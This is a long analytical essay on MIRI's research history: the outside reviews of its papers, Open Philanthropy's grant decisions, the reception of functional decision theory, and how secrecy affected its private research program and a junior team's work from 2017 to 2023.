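The most thorough outside assessment came from Open Philanthropy, a funder that was deciding in 2016 how much money to give MIRI. Its staff had found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate. MIRI was outside mainstream academia, and much of its research did not belong to any one subfield, so few people clearly had the background to judge it.

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. The funder had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, to learn what an additional researcher might contribute. The funder also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's advisers. The selection was therefore not simply MIRI's best work.

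Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and the machine learning researcher Christopher Olah. Steinhardt and Amodei had already argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Three of those papers had two external reviewers each, and the fourth had only one because qualified people were hard to find. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

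The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI thought more impressive than its older work. MIRI had not written it up yet, and asked Open Philanthropy, which was commissioning external reviews, to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation in person. So two years before the new policy, MIRI's caution and the lack of a finished paper had already kept its strongest result from outside experts.

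### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the external reviews of the three finished papers and the advisers' reviews that the organization had permission to publish. The reviewers gave their ratings in words rather than numbers. External reviewers estimated how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results, while advisers compared each paper's promise with that of other AI safety work.

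Fallenstein and Kumar's "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" did best with outsiders. HOL is a formal logic that proof-checking programs use, and the paper deals with the Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor. Suppose a program has to check and install a new version of itself, which must check the next version, and so on for *n* rounds. In Fallenstein and Kumar's approach, each round requires one more assumption that a certain kind of enormous infinite set exists. If a copy of HOL embedded inside HOL can prove a statement using *n* of these assumptions, the statement is true in the outer logic given *n* + 1 of them. Fallenstein and Kumar also wrote software that proves theorems of this kind automatically.

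The external reviewer called the paper exceptionally well written and an important milestone, and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer's main reservation was that the paper did not try the method on any actual self-updating program. The two advisers were less interested. One rated the work "fairly typical" in promise for AI safety. The other thought it the most impressive MIRI paper they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual". Both doubted that advanced AI systems would reason by proving theorems.

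**Inductive Coherence**, a forerunner of logical induction, gives an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve the longer it runs and respect certain logical relationships in the limit. One external reviewer saw no reason why these properties were the right ones for real decision-makers, and suspected that a user who stopped the algorithm early could not tell how far its answer was from the final one.

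The algorithm is also slow. Its running time is double-exponential in *n*, the number that sets how good the approximation is. If it took exactly 2^(2^*n*) steps, it would need about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and about 18 billion billion for *n* = 6.

The other external reviewer wanted examples in which the algorithm produced sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not, and pointed to uncited related work on the complexity of proofs. An adviser found the paper better written than most but doubted that it offered much insight that would apply to real systems. This adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is.

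The first external reviewer had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and wrote that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer, who had not read those papers carefully, asked readers to be very skeptical of part of this assessment. The reviewer was also enthusiastic about the general area.

"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" received the harshest reviews. It considers a learner that chooses among many forecasters but finds out only later whether each forecast was right, just as someone predicting the output of a long computation must wait for it to finish. If the delays grow fast enough, the learner gets very little feedback. When the answer to question *n* takes about *eⁿ* steps to arrive, a learner that has faced a million questions has seen only about 13 answers. The paper proves that a learner can still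 come to match a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the available information, provided that such a forecaster is in the pool.

One external reviewer found several problems in the proof of the main theorem but suspected that the authors could repair it with considerable effort. This reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up properly in a month or two. The second reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". An adviser saw no substantial technical contribution.

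The external reviewers disagreed about how new the paper was. The first listed nearly a dozen earlier works on delayed feedback and pointed out that one of them covered some cases with unbounded delays, contrary to MIRI's description of that work. The second knew of no one else who had considered unbounded delays. MIRI had missed relevant literature, and the second reviewer probably had too.

### The verdict and the grant

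Open Philanthropy summarized the reviewed work as technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. It compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought the lack of supervision mattered because a supervised student would have produced substantially more in the same time.

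Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

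The funder also criticized MIRI's insularity, at a time when MIRI was still publishing its research. The funder believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI if they worked on it. It was also concerned about MIRI's limited engagement with academia, and noted that only Taylor, a recent hire, had much hands-on experience with machine learning.

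As a result, Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date. Many of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving the money had little to do with the papers. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, wanted more variety in the field's approaches, and thought it owed MIRI something for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. It also thought its evaluation might be wrong.

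### MIRI's reply

Soares said he agreed with almost all of the review that estimated the work would take a graduate student a day or two, and that neither the coherence paper nor the convergence paper was particularly compelling by itself. He accepted that the convergence proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications.

According to Soares, the two papers were interesting because of how they related to each other. One gave a way to respect logical relationships between statements, so that the probabilities of two statements that cannot both be true never add up to more than 1. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, so that after seeing many digits of pi, a reasoner would find a distant digit as likely to be a 3 as a 5. The simplest methods for doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction. A reviewer with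 only one of the papers could not have seen the connection.

Soares also pointed out an apparent mistake by the first reviewer of the convergence paper, who had asked why it did not use a standard algorithm that weights each forecaster by past success. Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to defeat that algorithm. In the example, one flip of a fair coin determines all the outcomes in a batch, and each batch is longer than the last. The right forecast before each flip is 50 percent. But after a long batch of heads, the forecaster who always predicts heads has such a good record that the algorithm puts the probability of heads in the next batch near 100 percent.

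Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy had asked Soares to predict them. His forecasts for the external reviewers can be compared with what happened.

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unimpressed reviews |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two critical reviews |
| *Optimal Predictors*, a draft by Vanessa Kosoy | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |
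| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | One very favorable review |

Soares was broadly right about the coherence and convergence papers. But he had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the convergence result incorrect, and he gave the best-received paper only a 10 percent chance of a good review. He gave the game theory paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein at least a 40 percent chance of impressing outsiders, but it was not among the five papers that Open Philanthropy assessed.

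Yudkowsky supplied a more general defense, also written before the reviews. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, which reviewers who had not spent years on the problem would think they could have come up with themselves. He thought a difficult-looking proof marked a place where MIRI was still "flailing around". This defense has some merit, since a good definition often looks obvious once someone has written it down, but it gives outsiders no way to tell a deep simple idea from a trivial one. Soares acknowledged this difficulty and hoped it would shrink as MIRI built up a record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

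### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

MIRI released the logical induction paper in September 2016, and a condensed version appeared the following year at TARK, an academic conference on rationality and knowledge. The external reviewers had not seen this result, but anyone with the right training could now judge it.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the annual rate of its first grant. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the decision largely to a "very positive review" of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher. This researcher was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and had the respect of at least one of the funder's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody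 with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

The Open Philanthropy Project was still skeptical of the value of MIRI's research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other safety work. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quoted the passage about the favorable review and said that the funder might give more if MIRI could use the money well and raise at least half of its funding elsewhere.

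One enthusiastic expert's opinion is weak evidence of how the field as a whole would have judged logical induction. But MIRI published its best result, a qualified outsider read it, and the field's largest funder revised its opinion within about a year. This bears directly on MIRI's later secrecy policy, because it could not have happened if the paper had stayed inside MIRI.

### Functional decision theory among philosophers

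MIRI's work on decision theory had a different audience, because philosophers have argued about rational choice for decades. In October 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares posted a paper on functional decision theory. They proposed that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function its reasoning computes, both in itself and in anything else that computes the same function. An agent that did this would cooperate with its exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

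The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revisions and still had serious problems. In December 2018 Schwarz explained his objections on his blog, which is unusual for a referee. He thought the paper made a significant point but faulted its clarity, arguments and handling of the existing literature.

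Schwarz also thought the theory was wrong, and treated this as a separate matter. In one of his examples, a blackmailer threatens to reveal a man's secret, and paying would be better for the man than having it come out. According to functional decision theory, he should refuse, because blackmailers leave people alone if they can predict a refusal. Schwarz agreed that being the kind of person who refuses may be useful, but he denied that this makes refusing rational for someone who already faces the threat and will only make things worse for himself.

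Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, made a similar objection on LessWrong in September 2019. In his example, a person must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if she foresaw that the person would choose the right-hand one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she has told the person in a note that she predicted "right", so the person knows the bomb is there. Functional decision theory still recommends taking the left-hand box, even though the person will burn to death.

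Defenders replied that someone who reliably goes left will almost never face a bomb and will almost always save $100, so the policy does better across all the cases the predictor might create. MacAskill argued that the person in front of the bomb is not choosing across all those cases. The two sides disagree about what a theory of rational choice should evaluate, and clearer writing would not resolve this.

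MacAskill also argued that there is often no fact about which function a physical object is computing, which would leave the theory's advice undefined. MIRI's 2014 agenda had already raised a similar question about copies written in different programming languages and left it open.

In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defense of functional decision theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher. The title comes from a story about a man who learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, in whichever city Death has predicted he will be. Causal decision theory gives him unstable advice, because if he expects to stay in Damascus he should flee to Aleppo, and if he expects to flee he should stay. Under functional decision theory he should stay, because Death will be waiting in either city and staying saves him the trip.

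The two papers differ in content as well as authorship, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. But philosophers were evidently willing to publish the theory when a member of their profession helped present it. The rejection therefore reflects how Yudkowsky and Soares wrote more than whether their subject was acceptable. Publication didn't settle whether the theory is right, because journals regularly print arguments that most of their readers reject.

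### Lack of context or sound judgment?

Soares accepted part of the blame for how badly MIRI's papers communicated. In the footnote to the 2018 announcement where he complained about the lack of a suitable venue, he also apologized for its effect on his writing. He said that every paper he had written for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what had confused him and how the result showed that he was less confused. Elsewhere in the post, he said that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing and why.

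A sympathetic reader could conclude that the reviewers lacked context. They read two papers separately that mattered mainly as a pair, most of them never saw logical induction, and Christiano, who knew the subject best, was the most hopeful. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without more discussion than they had time for. If that was true, their reaction was weak evidence about the quality of the work. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed by 80 percent of good work in this area and 95 percent of poor work. Someone who began by thinking MIRI's work was equally likely to be good or poor would, after one unimpressed review, still give it a 46 percent chance of being good.

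The favorable review of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper counts against this defense. That paper addressed an established research community, Kumar was a major contributor to the software it used, and the reviewer understood and admired it despite Soares's low expectations. Outsiders could recognize good technical work by MIRI when it came in a form they knew. Critics of the convergence paper generally understood it too. Soares accepted many of their points, and they found gaps in the proof and missing references that were unrelated to MIRI's larger purpose. With closer contact, specialists would probably have caught those problems before publication, so insularity was doing some harm to MIRI's research even while it was still published.

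More context might not have changed judgments on a separate question, whether the research would help make AI safe. Soares did not think practical AI systems would be based on logic, and he did not expect that, by default, their builders would have a principled understanding of how the systems reasoned. He attributed most of his disagreement with the advisers to two other beliefs: that aligning powerful AI would be much harder without such understanding, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI people built first.

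So far, the evidence favors the advisers on the second of these beliefs. One of them predicted in 2016 that developers would train systems to reason well and then have to find out by experiment how reliable they were, which is roughly what developers now do. MIRI's leaders moved closer to the advisers' view in 2024, when they closed the agent foundations team because they doubted its work would yield results soon enough. The first belief remains unsettled, and the reviews could not have tested it. If Soares was right about it, agent foundations could have been worth attempting even though it was unlikely to succeed, and Open Philanthropy made a similar bet in 2017.

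## What came of the private research of 2017 to 2020?

MIRI had already begun its new research directions, including a search for more transparent ways to build AI, when Open Philanthropy increased its support in October 2017. Outside experts could not review this work as they had reviewed MIRI's papers on logic and learning. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from MIRI's reports to supporters. MIRI sounded less hopeful in these reports over time, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed".

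### Three years of progress reports

MIRI had high hopes for the program in 2018. Fallenstein had started its predecessor about three years earlier, unsure whether her intuitions were right. New lines of inquiry had opened since then, and the staff wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some hoped it would eventually help with every basic problem in aligning AI systems that carry out limited tasks. In its review of the year, MIRI called progress "steady and significant" but much slower than it wanted, partly because of the usual difficulties of software development.

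In December 2019, MIRI (2019) gave donors Soares's account of the past year. He said progress had been slower than he expected but felt steady, because each week he was less confused than the week before. For example, he said, researchers might notice that three seemingly unrelated problems all needed order theory, the mathematics of ranking and precedence, which would simplify their frameworks. He was disappointed to have spent so much time strengthening those frameworks, since he had expected more exciting results by then, but he still expected such results "reasonably soon".

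MIRI added that in research of this kind, years can pass between sizeable results. That is true, but it made the reports weak evidence about whether the approach would work. A group can go years without a result whether or not it is on the right track, and a researcher with a mistaken theory can also feel less confused about it every week. Neither Soares nor the donors could therefore infer much from his feeling of progress.

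A year later he had changed his mind. In the December 2020 update, MIRI quoted him as saying that the project had failed in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. One reason was the slow pace of the research. He thought the alignment field was working to a deadline, so a group moving too slowly would do better to give up and try something else. MIRI did not stop the work at once, but told its newsletter readers that it was "scaling back". Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

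In the same update, MIRI reported that it had largely moved its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and that many researchers had spent the year living and working together in quarantine groups. The researchers said that work felt faster there, with shorter feedback cycles and more experiments aimed at the questions that mattered most. MIRI described its move away from the 2017 directions as the biggest change of course to result from this new way of working. If that is right, its earlier way of working had probably delayed the discovery that the program was in trouble. MIRI could have avoided that delay, but secrecy was not obviously to blame, since the researchers were hardly more open to outsiders in quarantine than they had been in Berkeley. The evidence is only a self-report from an unusual year.

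### Why the insiders could not name the cause

Soares wrote that he was uncertain whether the program failed because of "implementation failures on our part", the "inherent difficulty of the domain" or "flaws in the underlying theory". He had supplied some of the program's original ideas, led the organization that ran it, and could read its code and question everyone who worked on it. Outsiders have much less evidence than he did, and so less basis for being sure that secrecy ruined the program or that the theory was hopeless from the start.

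Soares was not a neutral judge, since he was partly responsible if the execution was poor. Staff who worked under him might also have seen problems that he missed. But he listed MIRI's own failures first, which someone protecting his reputation would probably not do.

His uncertainty makes more sense given that only one team had tried. Poor management, a very hard problem and a false theory can all look the same from inside a project, because each can lead to months without results. Scientists usually tell such explanations apart by having someone else try the same idea. If a second team had got much further with MIRI's theory, MIRI's execution would have looked like the problem, but if several capable teams had got stuck at the same point, the theory or the domain would have. Nobody outside MIRI could try without the technical details, so the secrecy policy helped to make the cause of the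 failure unknowable. Publishing might not have solved this, because few researchers elsewhere wanted to replace gradient descent, and perhaps none would have tried.

MIRI's update slightly favors the first explanation. Many staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory and thought they might rescue the projects by "discovering and correcting failures in how we approached this research". But people who have spent three years on a theory are often the last to abandon it, and the projects don't seem to have been rescued. MIRI (2024) reported that it supported the program on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, and described no revival before it turned to policy and communications.

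### The missing record

MIRI does not appear to have released any code, technical results or postmortem from the program. In July 2025, MIRI's *Research* page gave three papers as examples of its past alignment work. They covered AI systems that accept correction from their programmers, logical induction, and a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited computing power. None came from the new research directions. The page is only a selection, so this is weak evidence by itself, but MIRI's later strategy updates do not mention any release either.

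The paper that Soares promised on the original tiling problem does not appear to have come out, although MIRI still listed it as forthcoming in its review of 2018. His claim to have a result was the easiest of the program's claims for outsiders to test, because the problem was public and other mathematicians could have checked the proof. The same review listed a different tiling result, by Sam Eisenstat, as perhaps MIRI's most significant public result of the year on trust in successors. Eisenstat had solved a version of the problem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. Researchers could build on Eisenstat's result, but all they knew about Soares's was that he said he had one.

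Edward Kmett's public code is not a release from the private program, though it may look like one. Kmett is a prolific developer of open-source software in Haskell, the language MIRI used for much of its private research. He joined MIRI in November 2018 to continue designing a programming language for complex software with known desirable properties. MIRI (2018) described this research as independent of the new directions.

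MIRI kept finished results private for years mainly because it feared they could reveal ways to speed up AI. Without a record, outsiders cannot check whether that danger was real. The policy may have prevented some harm if the program did produce such ideas, but if it didn't, MIRI gave up outside help when it had no dangerous ideas to protect. The program's failure doesn't settle this, because researchers can fail to build what they wanted and still find something dangerous.

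No one can tell whether an outside specialist would have saved MIRI time. Order theory is an established branch of mathematics, and if Soares's illustration reflected a real episode, a specialist might have suggested the connection on the first day, but the connection might equally have been obscure. Because MIRI has not described its dead ends, anyone who now looks for an alternative to gradient descent may repeat them.

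MIRI had some reason to stay quiet while staff still hoped to revive the research. But it could have said when each strand began and ended, how many people worked on it, and what first made them doubt it, all without revealing any dangerous mathematics. In late 2025, in a discussion of MIRI's new fundraiser, someone asked for much the same information, including the hours spent on secret projects and the general kind of work involved. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that people somewhat overestimated how much of MIRI's reticence came from the fear of speeding up AI. He said MIRI did not publish complete lists of outputs and budgets mainly because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things "without exhaustive justification of each one". He was not talking about a postmortem specifically, but his answer suggests that MIRI's record is thin partly because MIRI prefers to disclose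 little.

### What MIRI published in the same years

Some of MIRI's best-known public work dates from the same period:

- *Embedded Agency* (2018–2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, presented the problems of the agent foundations agenda as parts of a single subject.
- *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant, concerns AI systems that training turns into optimizers with goals of their own. Evolution did something similar when it selected people for reproduction and produced people who use birth control.
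- Garrabrant's Cartesian frames (2020) leave open not only where an agent ends and its environment begins, but also the order of events in time and which parts of an agent count as agents themselves.
- Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism (2020) deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. Kosoy hoped it would make the mathematical theory of learning useful for many problems that had seemed out of its reach.

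The paper on learned optimization is the most relevant of these to the dispute about openness. Hubinger worked on it as a MIRI intern, and van Merwijk, Mikulik and Skalse were outside collaborators. MIRI said in its 2019 fundraising post that producing the paper had significantly clarified its own thinking and influenced the corresponding part of *Embedded Agency*. It was also very happy with the research the paper had prompted elsewhere. So MIRI was benefiting, at the height of its secrecy policy, from the kind of exchange with outsiders that its private program lacked.

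MIRI's own scores for its public research were lower. Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, predicted how much progress MIRI would publish in 2018 in each of five areas and later scored the results. On his scale, 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| World-models of agents inside the world | 3 | 1 |
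| Trust in successors and other delegates | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding subsystems with conflicting goals | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The public results fell short of the forecast in three areas and exceeded it in none. But MIRI had kept more of its research private that year than Garrabrant expected, so the scores depend on how much it chose to publish as well as on its progress. MIRI said the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress. It then stopped registering such predictions because it could not foresee what it would disclose. Secrecy thus removed one of the few ways outsiders could hold MIRI to a forecast.

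The four public works show that people at MIRI could produce ideas that interested others while the policy was in force. In late 2020, for instance, Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote an overview of Cartesian frames. But MIRI's open and closed research differed in many other ways, so any difference in their success may not be due to openness.

The private program had a much harder aim. Its leaders wanted practical foundations for building AI that people could align, and they gave up when they no longer expected to find them in time. Nobody held Cartesian frames to that standard, but when Soares and Yudkowsky applied a similar one to agent foundations in 2024, they closed the team. The private researchers may also have found frameworks that theorists would have admired. Showing that one piece of mathematics unifies three problems, for example, could have made a respectable paper. If MIRI had published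 a few papers like that, the program would look more productive today, but it would still have failed at its main task.

The two programs also had different staff. The private one relied heavily on engineers, and researchers had some say in whether they worked publicly or privately. Hubinger wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that MIRI had agreed to let him keep his agenda public. Kmett also did some of his work in the open. After about 16 months at MIRI, he wrote that some of his projects did not seem to work "behind closed doors" because he needed much more outside feedback. He still helped with the private projects when they came close to his expertise. If researchers like these tended to choose public work, MIRI's public output would look better partly because the projects that could gain most from openness were already public. Comparing the two programs would then overstate how much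 the private one could have gained by publishing.

### A later verdict from inside MIRI

In the discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, Sabien gave his personal view of several MIRI projects. He called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He thought an ambitious research push involving many people was "absolutely the right bet", but said it had produced "(essentially) nothing".

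Sabien dated this push to 2020 and 2021, which does not match any large program that MIRI has described. MIRI (2024) said it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. He most likely meant the new research directions. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI used the same phrase, "research push", for that work, which began in 2017 and was large, speculative and unsuccessful. In an earlier discussion, Sabien mentioned providing operations support to a team that had worked continuously since 2017, so he may have dated the program by the part he saw. He could also have meant a later private effort that MIRI never announced.

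If he did mean the new research directions, he judged their results more harshly than Soares did, but was kinder about the decision to try them. He also measured the success of the two programs differently. He credited agent foundations with influencing how people discuss agency, which is a real achievement but falls well short of making AI safe. He faulted the later push for producing nothing, without saying what it would have needed to produce to count as a success.

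Starting a research program can be the right decision even if the program fails, provided that its chance of success and possible benefits justified the effort. Sabien said the idea "had a shot at being amazing", but he did not say how likely that was. He added that MIRI's private estimates of whether its projects would work had been fairly accurate. MIRI has published no such estimates for this program, and the expectations it did publish were too hopeful. Staff did not expect the research to die soon, but two years later they gave up on it as their main focus. Even if MIRI was right to start the program in 2017, it had to decide again each year whether to continue, and whether to keep working without outside critics.

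## Did secrecy and a closed circle cost researchers useful feedback?

MIRI published too little about its private program for anyone to check whether outside critics would have shortened it. A smaller project is better documented. From September 2022 to September 2023, Soares mentored a team of junior researchers at MIRI who worked under rules about what they could share. Four of the six members later discussed the project publicly in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a written dialogue on LessWrong. Kwa had been on the team, and Bird Concept and Raemon are the usernames of the two people who questioned him.

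This project was separate from Garrabrant's agent foundations group, although it ended up working on closely related questions. It was also just one small team of beginners, so its troubles may not be typical of MIRI. But it is the only closed MIRI project whose members have described in detail how secrecy affected their work.

### A year of false starts

The team began with Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Kwa. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 from MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers, and Jeremy Gillen arrived in May. Barnett had a master's degree, but in physics. According to Kwa, none of the others had more than a year and a half of research experience.

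Soares talked with the team for about four hours a day during one week in six. If those were five-day weeks, the team got 20 hours every six weeks, or more than three hours a week on average, which is more than many doctoral students get from their advisers. But the conversations were so far apart that someone whose question came up at a random moment would have waited about two weeks on average for the next one (5/6 × 2.5 weeks), and at worst five. A short meeting every week would have cut the average wait to half a week. Kwa would have preferred that, but Soares said he would find it more burdensome. The team also had an open text channel, which Kwa found less useful.

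They originally set out to describe the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a point at which an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment does not. Barnett recalled that they asked how existing alignment proposals would fail at that point, and hoped to write something as useful as *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper on AI systems that acquire goals in training. They never wrote such a piece, and moved on to studying idealized "consequentialist" thinking, in which an agent picks actions for their results.

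Kwa said that for most of the year the team would examine an angle, realize that it was intractable or not what they wanted, and drop it after anything from a few days to a few months. He thought they learned very little each time. Some of the work concerned symbolic AI, an older approach in which programmers give a machine explicit rules. The team read papers on SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true, and built one from scratch. Kwa later thought they should have looked at other modern descendants of symbolic AI, and he still did not know why most attempts at it had failed. Secrecy explains little of this gap in his knowledge, because he could have asked a specialist without revealing any of Soares's ideas.

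Kwa was frustrated by the lack of concrete problems and asked Soares what else he would approve of. They came up with two projects. One was to build a system whose workings could be inspected and that could solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" is the trophy. The other was to understand how neural networks transfer a style. Kwa spent parts of several months on them and made little progress. When he asked for advice, he learned that Soares had never been very excited about either.

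Gillen described a more productive episode, in which he wanted the simplest possible agent that could learn about the world without losing track of what its goal referred to. He built it around a Bayes net, a map of variables and the probabilistic links between them, because an agent can redraw one part of the map in more detail without changing the part that defines its goal. Barnett then pointed out that this agent apparently could not plan to gather evidence. To see the value of looking something up, an agent has to predict that it will then know more and choose better, so it needs a model of its own future planning.

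The team had stumbled onto the questions behind MIRI's public work on logical induction and trust in successors. Gillen came away with more respect for that work, but said the episode led to no insights new to other people. Demski and Garrabrant worked for the same organization and knew those questions as well as anyone, but in the dialogue none of the four mentions consulting them.

### A rule that spread

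Members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but needed Soares's approval to share ideas that came from him outside the project. This rule was moderate on paper but difficult in practice, because the purpose of the project was for members to absorb Soares's way of thinking.

Suppose Soares describes an unusual way of looking at goals, one member uses it to find a flaw in a published proposal, and another turns the flaw into a small theorem. It is unclear whose theorem that is. Kwa said that before showing a result like this to a friend elsewhere, the members would have needed a long conversation about which insights touched on which ideas, and which other ideas those came from. He thought this "really disincentivized us from sharing anything".

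MIRI's closed retreats and research rooms had a simpler rule: nothing left the room, so nobody had to trace where an idea came from. Hebbar's team was allowed to share some things, but doing so took effort every time, and it was easier to keep quiet. Even after the project ended, Kwa left things out when he explained Soares's research method in the dialogue, because he was unsure how much Soares would want him to share. The method was to find two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible, and then work through cases and try to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. Kwa was vague about the second step even though he considered it basically normal research, for which he recommended George Pólya's book on solving mathematical problems.

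Soares remembered a different rule. In the comments under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, he wrote that the team's duty to keep things private was to Hebbar and Hebbar's best judgment, not to him. He said he had tried to tell the whole team this on various occasions, but perhaps had not succeeded. Kwa had at first called secrecy about Soares's ideas a precondition of working with him, but then corrected himself, saying that Soares had demanded it only in a couple of cases and that the team had generally preferred to get his input.

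If Soares's account is right, Hebbar could have approved a conversation with an outsider at any time, and the team was keeping some secrets that nobody had asked it to keep. That extra secrecy is hard to defend even for someone who took the danger seriously, and a page of written rules might have prevented it.

### How dangerous was it to talk?

Kwa said the team was cautious because it believed Soares and Yudkowsky had a mindset that was good for making AI more capable as well as for aligning it. If the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers, that mindset might spread through their community and then to OpenAI. Kwa came to think that the team lacked evidence for this and should have shared more. He argued that because they were stuck, their ideas were probably not very dangerous and outside mentoring would have been more valuable to them.

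A commenter called the original belief extraordinary, and Kwa responded with some very rough odds. He multiplied the chance that the mindset would help people build more capable AI by the chance that it would spread:

| | Useful for capabilities | Spreads if the team is careful (15%) | Spreads if it talks to many people (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's estimate after the project | 15% | about 2% | 7.5% |
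| What he would have said earlier | 45% | about 7% | 22.5% |

On the later estimate, talking widely adds about 5 percentage points of risk. If the harm from a leak would equal the benefit of a breakthrough, talking widely makes sense only if it raises the chance of a breakthrough by more than 5 points. A team this inexperienced may not have been able to gain that much. Kwa's figures therefore do not clearly support his view that the team should have shared more, unless the harm from a leak would have been much smaller than the benefit of a breakthrough.

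But these figures are for talking to many people. Showing a summary to one trusted critic would have added far less risk and might have brought much of the benefit. Kwa made a related suggestion, that a group like his could work in public until it started to get impressive results and then go private, since it was unlikely to produce a breakthrough all at once. A commenter objected that this is not how information works, presumably because ideas released early can still help someone reach the dangerous result. Kwa replied that researchers do not follow up everything they could in theory deduce, so holding back the first impressive paper matters most. The team had posted some less dangerous ideas on the Alignment Forum, a public site for alignment research, but only once.

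Soares thought people were overstating his position. He gave some probability to coming up with ideas that could speed up AI if he tried, which is very different from being confident that any particular idea would work. He pointed out that most ideas do not work. Believing that one might come up with such ideas is a coherent reason for caution, but a researcher can hold that belief through any number of years without results.

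### The critic who came late

Shortly before the dialogue, the team talked to someone Kwa calls Buck, very likely Buck Shlegeris, whom MIRI had named in 2018 as one of its researchers and a contact for job applicants. Buck pointed out enough problems with the research, and with the team's account of how it would help, that Kwa said he would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for the team to expect many easy discoveries.

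A critic could have made this criticism without any secret details, after reading a page about what the team was trying to do and why it hoped to succeed where others had not. The rule on sharing discouraged conversations at that level of detail but did not forbid them, so the delay was due at least as much to insularity as to secrecy. The critic had even worked at MIRI, yet the team heard from him only after most of its year had passed.

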